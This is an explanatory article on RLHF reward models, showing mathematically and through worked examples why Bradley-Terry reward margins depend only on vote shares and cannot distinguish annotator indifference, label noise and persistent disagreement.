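# Why Bradley-Terry reward margins cannot tell annotator disagreement from noise or indifference

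## How comparisons between responses become a reward margin

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model gives each response a single numerical score, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. The reward margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

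Reward models of this kind usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the reward margin between two responses into the probability that a person chooses one over the other. A large margin means that people choose one response much more often, and a margin of zero means that they choose each equally often. An even split can arise because people don't care which response they get, because their labels are unreliable, or because half of them firmly want one response while the other half firmly want the other. A developer who knew the cause would do nothing about indifference, get better labels if the existing ones were unreliable, and decide whom the language model should serve if opinion were really divided.

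### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a standard three-stage pipeline, which OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained language model learns to follow instructions by imitating responses that people wrote. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness, nobody can write down the one correct answer. Comparing two responses is much easier than writing an ideal one.

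In the next stage, an annotator compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model outputs "Jacob Zuma". Another outputs Cyril Ramaphosa's name with advice to check a recent source, and the annotator prefers this response. The training record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

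Interfaces differ in what they let annotators express beyond which response is better. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which has no tie because the number of points is even. In that work, as in others, the developers reduced the answer to a binary label before training the reward model, so the label did not distinguish strong preferences from faint ones. The label is also relative, so the chosen response may be wrong too, only less wrong than the other.

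According to Lambert, professional workforces produce much of this data for the most popular language models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers but does not describe how their choices enter training.

Developers commonly build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons.

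In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, the policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The policy maximises

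average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. If someone added ten points to the score of every response to a prompt, the best policy for that prompt would stay the same. The policy learns from differences between scores, which is to say from margins.

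Developers now use preference-trained reward models alongside automatic checkers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes a reinforcement learning stage that sends each response to a verifier or a reward model, depending on the task. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, uses a Bradley-Terry reward model in its final stage to score the open-ended quality that no program can check. Some developers have moved to generative reward models, which write their ratings as text, though NVIDIA still trained the ones in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on human comparisons.

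### From a vote to a margin

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Economists call the formula a binary logit model of choice (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

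Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and about 0.69 when the scores are equal. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly linearly with the gap. Developers adjust the network to lower the average loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

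Now suppose that many people label the same pair. Let p be the share of all their labels that favour A, whoever gave them. This share is the pooled preference probability. If m is the margin r(A) − r(B), the average loss on the pair is

L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

The slope of L with respect to m works out to σ(m) − p. It is negative while the predicted probability is too low and positive once it is too high, so the loss has a single minimum, where σ(m) = p. Solving for m gives

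m = log(p / (1 − p))

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of A, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The margin that best fits a pair is therefore the log-odds of the pooled preference probability, so it depends only on the vote share.

| Share of labels for A | Odds | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

For the 60% row, a margin of 0.41 gives an average loss of 0.673, slightly below the 0.693 from a margin of 0. A margin of 2.20, which would be right for a 90% vote, gives 0.984, because the model assigns a probability of only 10% to the 40% of labels that went to B. Overconfidence therefore raises the loss far more here than treating the two responses as equal. The margin also changes faster as the vote approaches 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while moving from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

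The scores themselves have no such meaning. Adding a constant to both leaves the margin and the loss unchanged, so comparisons can identify only differences, as Liu and colleagues note. *Rufus-Air* reports scores from one reward model on three public preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, the chosen responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. In Arena Human Preference, the rejected responses averaged 12.08, about 16 points above the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. *Rufus-Air* warns against ranking the datasets by these figures, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero across datasets.

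A pair rarely has enough labels to compute a share. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset has about half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears in only one comparison. With one label, the observed share is either 0% or 100%, and the log-odds of both are infinite. The margins stay finite in practice largely because one network produces all the scores from the text, so each pair's margin also depends on how people voted on similar pairs. The training target is the share in the wider population, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) define in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. With enough data, a flexible enough network approaches the margin given by the log-odds formula, provided that the Bradley-Terry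 model holds across the responses.

### What the model assumes about a split vote

People read the margin as a difference in quality because of an older justification for the formula. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed what statisticians call a random-utility model, in which each item has a fixed value and every judgement of it adds a random error. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952.

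Applied to responses, the reasoning goes as follows. Response A has a value v(A), the same for everyone, and B has a value v(B). An annotator does not perceive these values exactly. What the annotator perceives is v(A) plus an error e(A), and v(B) plus an error e(B), and the annotator chooses whichever total is larger. So A wins whenever

e(B) − e(A) < v(A) − v(B)

and the probability of that depends on how the errors vary. Thurstone took them to be Gaussian. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and are independent with the same spread, then their difference follows a logistic distribution and the probability is exactly σ(v(A) − v(B)). According to Sun and colleagues, people prefer the logistic version because it fits data better and is more convenient mathematically. The choice changes the size of most margins (a 75% vote gives 1.10 under Bradley-Terry and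 0.67 under a Thurstone model whose error difference has a standard deviation of one), but an even vote gives zero under both.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81 on every pair, whether the annotators are comparing two jokes or two long proofs. The formula has no term for how hard a pair is to judge or for differences in what annotators want. Only the difference in value can vary from pair to pair, so a more evenly split vote always implies closer values. Under the formula, a 90% vote means the values are 2.20 apart, a 60% vote means they are 0.41 apart, and a 50% vote means the two responses are equally good.

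Sun and colleagues list the assumptions needed for the Bradley-Terry model to describe annotators. Each response has a single correct value. Each annotator judges with a personal bias and then chooses consistently with that judgment. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses is a new draw from the same logistic distribution every time. The model therefore allows for differences between people, but only as random variation around a shared value. Halpern and colleagues criticize the approach for treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth.

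One can use the formula without accepting all this. Sun and colleagues mention that the same equation follows if the scores are deterministic and the randomness lies in the comparison itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the model does not claim that human values are literally scalar. One can treat σ as a convenient curve for predicting votes. A margin of zero is then a forecast that about half of the labels will go to each response. Any statement about how good the responses are, or how much people care, needs a further assumption.

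### One pair and 100 annotators

Suppose that 100 annotators each label the same pair of responses once. The task is a forced choice, with no ties or abstentions, and the dataset doesn't record who gave which label. Fifty labels favour A and fifty favour B, so the pooled preference probability is 50% and the best-fitting margin is zero. At least three situations could produce this count, and real pairs will often mix them.

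In the first version, the prompt is a request for a pancake recipe, and the two responses differ only in the order of two sentences. None of the 100 annotators prefers either response, but they have to choose one in the interface, so each picks arbitrarily. This is indifference, which means that an annotator has little or no preference between the two responses. Something similar happens in practice. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen where the user was asked to choose between two completions with nearly the same content.

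In the second version, the labels are unreliable. The prompt asks for a long calculation, which A gets right and B gets wrong halfway through. Any of the annotators would choose A after working through both, but they are in a hurry, so they skim the responses and guess. This is label noise, meaning variation or error in a label that does not reflect a stable preference of the annotator. Unlike indifferent annotators, these annotators have a reason to prefer one response, but their labels don't record it. Many of them would give a different label if they saw the pair again the next day.

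In the third version, a writer has asked for comments on the first chapter of a novel. Response A is blunt about the chapter's faults, and response B mentions the same faults gently, after some praise. Fifty annotators want bluntness and would choose A every time, while the other fifty find A needlessly harsh and would choose B every time. This is persistent disagreement, meaning differences between annotators that remain when each of them judges the same pair again.

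## Why one pair of responses gives the same margin in all three cases

Suppose that the 100 annotators in each version are a random sample from a large population. For the pancake recipe and the calculation, the next annotator picks A with probability 1/2. For the novel chapter, each person is perfectly predictable, but the developer doesn't know which kind of person the next draw will bring, so the probability of a label for A is

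1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Each annotator labels the pair only once, so every label comes from a new draw. In all three versions, the 100 labels behave like 100 independent tosses of a fair coin, and the number of labels for A has a standard deviation of 5. The divided population therefore doesn't tend to split more evenly than a crowd of guessers.

### The likelihood depends only on the count

Let n be the number of labels on a pair and k the number that favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry model with margin m, each label for A has probability σ(m) and each label for B has probability σ(−m). The likelihood is the product of these probabilities:

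likelihood(m) = σ(m)^k × σ(−m)^(n − k)

This expression depends on the labels only through n and k, so two sets of labels with the same n and k have the same likelihood at every margin. Statisticians call k a sufficient statistic for m.

The likelihood peaks at the log-odds of the observed share k/n, which is also the margin that minimises the loss. With 50 labels on each side, this margin is zero, whatever made the annotators vote as they did. The standard error can't distinguish the cases either, because it depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak, which is also a function of n and k. A developer would report a margin of 0 with a standard error of 0.2 for the recipe, the calculation and the novel. Adding annotator names to the dataset would change nothing by itself, because the standard loss has no term that uses them.

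### What training does with a whole dataset

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what a reward model learns from many pairs at once, without assuming that true scores exist. They start from the distribution of training records. For any pair of responses A and B, they divide how often the record "A chosen, B rejected" occurs by how often A and B occur together in either order. The result is the pooled preference probability, p(A, B), which they call the conditional preference distribution.

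Their theorem splits the Bradley-Terry loss into a part that training cannot change and a part that it can:

average loss = C + Z × average of KL( p(A, B) ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B)) )

The average on the right runs over pairs, weighted by how often each appears in the dataset. C and Z do not depend on the scores. The proof first groups the records of each pair, whichever order the responses appear in. The loss on the pair is then the cross-entropy between p and q, the model's predicted probability for A. This equals the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the labels are, plus the KL divergence from p to q. The entropy terms go into C, so training can reduce only the divergences.

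If 70% of the labels on a pair favour A, a margin of zero gives a loss of 0.693, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is divergence. Moving the margin to 0.85 removes the divergence. The remaining 0.611 would be the same whether 30% of annotators firmly preferred B or everyone answered erratically, so a high residual loss on a pair does not show that annotators disagree.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces every pooled probability if any set of scores can. Otherwise, training leads to what they call a KL projection, the predictions closest to the pooled probabilities among all those that Bradley-Terry scores can make. They checked this on synthetic data that no Bradley-Terry model could fit exactly. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores, measured against the projection, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The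 average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points on data that did follow the model.

A Bradley-Terry model can always fit a single pair perfectly, because every share strictly between 0 and 1 equals σ(m) for some margin m. Misfit is therefore possible only with more than two responses. In either case, the training target is p(A, B), which annotators affect only through their combined vote.

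### Which populations fit the same vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how different the populations behind the same vote can be, without relying on Bradley-Terry or any other scoring formula. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting about the person, such as values, taste in style or a way of reading the task. When shown a pair, the annotator privately judges that A is better, B is better, or neither. "Neither" includes ties, refusals, abstentions and a sense that the two cannot be compared. The judgement may vary from one occasion to the next, with probabilities that depend on the type. Under forced choice, an annotator who judges "neither" picks A or B with equal probability.

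Call an annotator's probability of judging A better, minus the probability of judging B better, the annotator's lean. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers B to 1 for someone who always prefers A. Three numbers then describe the population's view of a pair:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean lean.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean between annotators. (It has no connection with the penalty weight τ in the policy's objective.)
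- α, the non-binary mass, is the average probability of "neither".

An annotator with lean l and probability a of "neither" judges A better with probability (1 − a + l)/2. The coin adds another a/2. The total is (1 + l)/2, from which a has disappeared. Averaging over annotators gives

P(label for A) = (1 + μ)/2

so τ has disappeared as well. The corresponding Bradley-Terry margin is log((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)).

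Saravanan and colleagues prove that, for a given μ, the values of τ and α compatible with the labels are exactly those that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Someone who answers "neither" with probability a cannot have a lean larger than 1 − a in either direction, and averaging this over annotators gives the limit on α. The square of a lean is never larger than its size, so the average square is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² gives the limit on the variance. Every point inside these limits is possible, because a population can be built for it. Identical annotators give τ = 0. A population of people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people who never have a preference gives the largest possible τ. Mixtures of these two populations cover everything between.

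For an even vote, μ = 0 and the limits reduce to τ + α ≤ 1, so the possible values of (τ, α) form a triangle. The three versions of the 100-annotator example are at its corners. The recipe is at (0, 1), because everybody's judgement is "neither". The novel is at (1, 0), because everybody has a firm preference and the two halves are as far apart as possible. The calculation is at (0, 0), if each hurried annotator picks A or B at random and would pick at random again the next day. In all three cases, and in any mixture of them, a vote is equally likely to go to A or B.

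The calculation also shows a limit of the model, which describes how annotators respond but does not represent what they would choose after checking the arithmetic. Its τ also needs careful interpretation, because Saravanan and colleagues note that stable differences may reflect values but may equally come from annotators reading the instructions differently.

The same ambiguity affects pairs with a clear winner. A 70/30 vote has μ = 0.4, which allows α up to 0.6 and τ up to 0.84 − α. These four populations all produce it:

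| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, at random | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Everyone prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 0 | 0.6 |

The margin is 0.85 in every row. In the second population, three people in ten firmly want B. In the third and fourth, nobody does, and all of B's labels come from coin tosses. A developer who wanted to protect minorities would have one to protect in the second population but not in the third, yet the reward model would receive the same labels in both cases. Only a unanimous vote removes the ambiguity, since μ = 1 or μ = −1 forces both τ and α to zero.

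The fair coin assumption may not hold, because real annotators without a preference may tend to click on the response that comes first. If they choose A with a probability other than one half, the labels identify only a combination of μ and α, and even the direction of opinion becomes uncertain. For example, a 70/30 vote for A could come from a population in which nobody has a preference and 70% click on the first response, which happens to be A. Randomising the order on the screen would remove this bias, but not a habit of choosing the longer response.

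### Why no statistical test can tell them apart

Suppose a test uses the anonymous labels on a pair to classify a population as divided or indifferent. If a divided population and an indifferent one have the same μ, their labels have the same distribution, so the test classifies each as divided with the same probability x. Its error rate is x for the indifferent population and 1 − x for the divided one. These rates add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. Saravanan and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem. It holds for any test and any sample size, and it extends to datasets of many pairs if the two populations have the same μ on every pair.

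They also prove that if one population needs better labels and the other needs personalised models, any decision rule that relies on anonymous labels must choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two cases.

A developer can still use the topic to guess why annotators split. Most people would guess that a split over sentence order in a recipe means indifference and that a split over abortion means disagreement. The labels add no evidence for either guess because they are equally probable under both explanations. In Bayesian terms, the odds between the explanations are the same after seeing the labels as before. A developer who starts out 90% sure that a pair is contested stays 90% sure after any number of evenly split votes.

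*What Does Disagreement Mean?* reports only synthetic experiments, none of which trains a reward model. One simulates 143 populations with μ = 0.4, spread over the permitted values of τ and α, and draws 100,000 anonymous labels from each. The estimated μ was essentially the same for all of them. Another tests a rule that uses only anonymous labels to choose one of three treatments for each pair. The rule did no better than chance, but this follows from the design, because the paper fixes the rule to choose the same treatment every time. The simulations confirm the algebra, but the support for the theorem comes from its proof, and its relevance to real data depends on how well the model describes real annotators.

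### How label errors shrink a margin

Annotators rarely guess on every label. More often they have a preference and sometimes record the wrong one. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model this as a random flip. (DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.) With probability ε, the flip rate, the dataset contains the opposite of the annotator's real choice. If d is the margin that error-free labels would give, the pooled probability becomes

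p = (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)

Since σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), this rearranges to

p − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(σ(d) − 1/2)

Flips therefore pull the vote towards an even split by a factor of 1 − 2ε. For a pair on which error-free labels would favour A by 90% to 10%, the effect is as follows:

| Flip rate | Share of labels for A | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
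| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Ordinary error shrinks the margin but doesn't change its sign. The margin is zero only if it would have been zero without error (d = 0) or if the labels carry no information (ε = 1/2). This is why all 100 annotators in the calculation example had to be guessing. If a fifth of the population had worked through both responses and chosen A, and the rest had guessed, the expected share would have been 60% and the margin 0.41. A developer with good reason to trust the annotators can therefore doubt that noise alone explains an even vote on a pair with one plainly better response, but that reason has to come from outside the labels.

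Errors that favour one side behave differently, because they can hide a strong preference even when most labels are correct. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a formula with a separate flip rate for each direction. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose A on reflection, but B is longer and sounds more confident. If 45% of the labels that should favour A go to B, and 5% of those that should favour B go to A, A's expected share of the votes is 0.5 (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1).

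Noise also resembles weak preference. The simulations in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) make the labeller less reliable by dividing every difference in reward by a temperature. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference. If the labeller got a pair right 90% of the time, either change would reduce that to 75%. The labels therefore don't reveal whether the labeller was careless or the difference was small.

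Margins also shrink in trained models, though the formula does not predict precisely by how much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random part of HH-RLHF and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the result. The average margin fell by half when about 16% of the labels were swapped for one model, DeBERTa, and about 33% for a larger one, Gemma-2-2B. For a perfectly fitted pair, the formula predicts that the margin halves when 25% or fewer of the labels are swapped. Gemma's margins shrank more slowly than that, so a network trained on limited data need not be at the population optimum.

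If the flip rate ε were known, the loss derived by Chowdhury and colleagues would correct for the flips on average. Their theory takes the rate as known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) instead estimates one flip rate for a whole set of comparisons, and notes that the rate is identifiable only below 1/2. A shared rate makes estimation possible because no share can exceed 1 − ε, however good the winning response is, so the most lopsided pairs limit how high the rate can be. A single pair can't determine the flip rate or the margin, because a 60% share fits both d = 0.41 with no flips and d = 2.20 with a flip rate of 37.5%.

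A shared rate is also not very realistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that preference data rests on subjective judgement and that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. It still counts 47.8% of the comparisons in SHP, a dataset of human choices, and 3.6% of those in HelpSteer as noisy. When each pair has only one anonymous label, counting noisy comparisons requires a standard for the right answer from outside the labels.

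The flip formula also describes disagreement. Suppose everyone records their choice correctly, but a fraction ε of the population has exactly the opposite preference, with margin −d where the majority has d. The pooled probability is then (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), which is the same formula, so an estimated flip rate of 20% could be the size of a minority. Applied to a 74% vote, a correction for 20% flips raises the margin from 1.05 to 2.20. This restores the annotators' real preference if the flips were errors, but if they came from a minority, it removes most of that minority's influence on the score.

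### What more data and larger networks can fix

More anonymous labels give a better estimate of the share. With an even vote, the standard error of the margin is 0.2 for 100 labels and 0.02 for 10,000. The developer becomes almost certain that the vote is even but still doesn't know why. Asking the same people again, or letting them declare a tie, would add information about the reason that more anonymous labels can't provide.

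A larger network has the same problem. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a neural reward model's predictions approach the true preference probability as data grows. That probability is 1/2 for the recipe, the calculation and the novel, so a perfect network would output a margin of zero for each. The network could tell from the text that one prompt is about cooking and another about fiction, but the labels don't show which topics divide people and which leave them indifferent, and the loss measures only how well the network predicts the vote.

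A separate problem is that most pairs in practice have only one label. One label cannot show whether annotators' votes would split evenly, so the network depends on pooling the labels of pairs it treats as similar.

The sampling error can be large even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels once from a Bradley-Terry model and kept them fixed. The response with the lower true score won in 33.6% of cases. The relationship they had found between data and performance without noise still held but was slightly less regular, and they suggest that more samples are needed to average out the noise. Label flips further increase the number of comparisons needed. The error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square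 root of the number of comparisons, so a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as many comparisons as clean labels to reach the same bound.

Finite data can also create margins where none should exist. *Aligning to Illusions* swapped half of the labels at random, which made the correct margin zero on every pair. The trained models still ordered responses partly by length, with a correlation of 0.39 between length and score, compared with 0.16 on the original labels.

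Pooling can also produce a margin near zero on pairs where every annotator agrees. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 calculations, each with one label from a careful annotator. A is correct in 500 of them and B in the other 500, but the network cannot do the arithmetic or otherwise tell the pairs apart. With 500 labels for each side, it predicts a margin near zero for every pair. A more capable network helps here because it can learn to check the calculations and move the margins away from zero. With enough data, it would do so for every pair on which annotators reliably agree, while the margin for the novel chapter would not change.

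## Whether comparisons among many responses can separate the cases

Reward models train on thousands of responses at once, and the scores have to fit all the votes together. The votes on other pairs therefore help a little in determining why one pair is split, because the Bradley-Terry model makes a prediction about any three responses, and the votes of a divided population can violate it.

### Log-odds that should add up

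If every response has a single score, A's margin over B plus B's margin over C equals A's margin over C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin equals the log-odds of the pooled vote, so the log-odds must add in the same way. If A beats B by 0.76 and B beats C by 0.76, A should beat C by 1.52, which corresponds to 82% of the vote for A.

Now suppose the annotators belong to two groups. For 70% of them, A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C. The other 30% have the opposite scores, so C is their favourite. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When comparing A with B, the larger group chooses A with probability σ(3) = 0.953 and the smaller group with probability 0.047, so the pooled share choosing A is 0.7 × 0.953 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.681.

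| Pair | 70% group | 30% group | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 95.3% | 4.7% | 68.1% | 0.76 |
| B over C | 95.3% | 4.7% | 68.1% | 0.76 |
| A over C | 99.8% | 0.2% | 69.9% | 0.84 |

The last figure is 0.84 instead of 1.52. The log-odds level off because the share of votes for A cannot exceed 70%, however far apart the responses are.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test. Write w(A, B) for the pooled log-odds of A over B. If one score per response fits every vote, then for any three responses

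w(A, B) + w(B, C) + w(C, A) = 0

In the example the sum is 0.67, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. If the pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry scores are 0.54 apart and predict votes of 63%, 63% and 75%. The imperfect fit raises the average training loss only from 0.621 to 0.627, which a developer would hardly notice. Estimating the sum also takes a lot of data, since its standard error is still 0.37 with 100 labels on each pair.

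A sum clearly above zero rules out the explanation that the votes are split only because the three responses are close in value. If A's value were 0.76 above B's, and B's were 0.76 above C's, A would get 82% of the votes against C. Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's Gaussian one would not change this conclusion, because it predicts 83%.

Most preference datasets don't allow the test. As Sun and colleagues observed, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so no three responses have all been compared with each other. A developer would have to treat similar responses as the same one, and the result would depend on which responses count as similar. Dong and colleagues study this through the reward model's internal representation of a response. If two responses have the same representation, the model must give them the same score, and it averages away any conflict between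 their votes. A richer representation separates them and exposes the conflict. In experiments on Jester (joke ratings) and Sushi (sushi rankings), adding dimensions to the representation increased the part of the loss that no single score could remove. A better network can therefore make the misfit easier to see, but it can't remove it.

### A minority that looks like error

A pooled share that levels off doesn't show that there is an opposed minority. If 30% of annotators have scores opposed to the larger group's, the pooled share is 0.7σ(d) + 0.3σ(−d), where d is the larger group's margin. As on a single pair, the share is the same if everybody has the larger group's scores but 30% of the labels are flipped. If 40% of annotators have the larger group's scores and 60% pick at random on every pair, the share is 0.4σ(d) + 0.3, which is also the same because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d).

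All three populations produce the same three vote shares: 68.1%, 68.1% and 69.9%. Their vote shares would still match if we added a fourth response, or any number of others. But three in ten people in the divided population rank C first, while nobody in the other two populations does.

This happens because opposite scores cancel. We can write σ(d) = 1/2 + h(d), where h(−d) = −h(d), so the pooled share on any pair is 1/2 plus the population's average of h. Two people with exactly opposite scores contribute h(d) + h(−d) = 0 on every pair, as do two people tossing coins. For every 100 people in the 70/30 population, 30 on one side cancel 30 on the other, and only the remaining 40 move the pooled share away from 1/2.

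Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the case of two equal groups with opposite preferences to prove that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of annotator in a population. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance and style, and that each person makes one comparison. If half the population has the weights β and the other half has −β, every pair of responses splits 50/50, whatever β is. Every reward margin is then zero, so the population passes the additivity test. For the novel chapter, if the two halves rank all possible comments in opposite orders, collecting votes on more comments only produces more even splits.

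A divided population can also pass without being a mirror image. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

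If every user follows the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%, and short against long is exactly even. The three log-odds are 0.013, −0.013 and 0, which sum to zero as the model requires, and the best-fitting scores are almost equal. A developer would conclude from the votes that length hardly matters, although two thirds of the users care about it a great deal.

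Other divisions produce patterns that random flips cannot. Suppose three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and the log-odds around it sum to 2.08 rather than zero, as Bradley-Terry requires. Random flips at a common rate below one half shrink each majority but never reverse it, so they can't turn a shared ranking into a cycle. However, a cycle could also come from errors that favour different responses on different pairs, or from individuals who judge each pair by a different standard.

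The cycle does not show up in a standard reward model's scores anyway. Each response wins one comparison by two votes to one and loses another by the same vote, so the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three equal scores and the margin is zero on every pair.

### What the scores recover instead

If the scores can't match every vote, they have to summarise the votes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what that summary is in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or a passing error of judgement. They assume that, given the hidden context, the annotator chooses the response with the higher utility.

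Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a reward model that can give each response any score, and a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a unique solution.

One can see why from the condition for the lowest loss. For each response a, it says that

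Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) + c × r(a) = Σ p(a, b)

where both sums run over all responses b and c is a small positive number that comes from the penalty. (A response's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides.) The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher score has to go with a higher total on the right, and this total is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses.

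The margin between two responses therefore depends partly on how each compares with the other responses. Shirali and colleagues extend the theorem to datasets in which some responses appear more often than others, and show how easily the order of a contested pair can change. In their example, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The vote between the first two responses is almost even, at 49.8% to 50.2%. When the third response makes up 2% of the data, training ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second. The groups' preferences are the same in both cases, and more data of the same kind would not help.

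They also looked for this effect in real opinions, using 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer to 1,519 questions, then simulated the comparisons those groups would make. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 of those.

Many developers would rather have the average utility, which accounts for how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which training does rank responses by average utility. The condition concerns how each person's utility for a response deviates from the population average for that response. These deviations must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The difference between two deviations must also be equally likely to be positive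 or negative, and it must be close to zero often enough that a small advantage in average utility shifts the vote.

Momentary errors can satisfy this condition. Lasting tastes can too, if how someone feels about one response reveals nothing about how they feel about the next. But tastes usually carry over between responses. A writer who likes one blunt comment will probably like others, so the deviations are not independent. In the 70/30 example, anyone who likes A more than average likes C less than average. The ranking is still correct there, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training can misorder two responses even if, in every pair, the majority favours the response with the higher average utility.

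A better algorithm would not fix this in general. They prove that any algorithm that learns scores deterministically from unlimited anonymous comparisons will rank average utilities incorrectly for some population. Their motivating example is an assistant for college applicants. Suppose that 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, while the other 20% need the information. Suppose also that including it lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit. If it raises each low-income user's utility by 10 units, average utility rises by 1.2. If it raises theirs by only 2, the average falls by 0.4. Every user votes the same way in both cases, with 80% against including the information.

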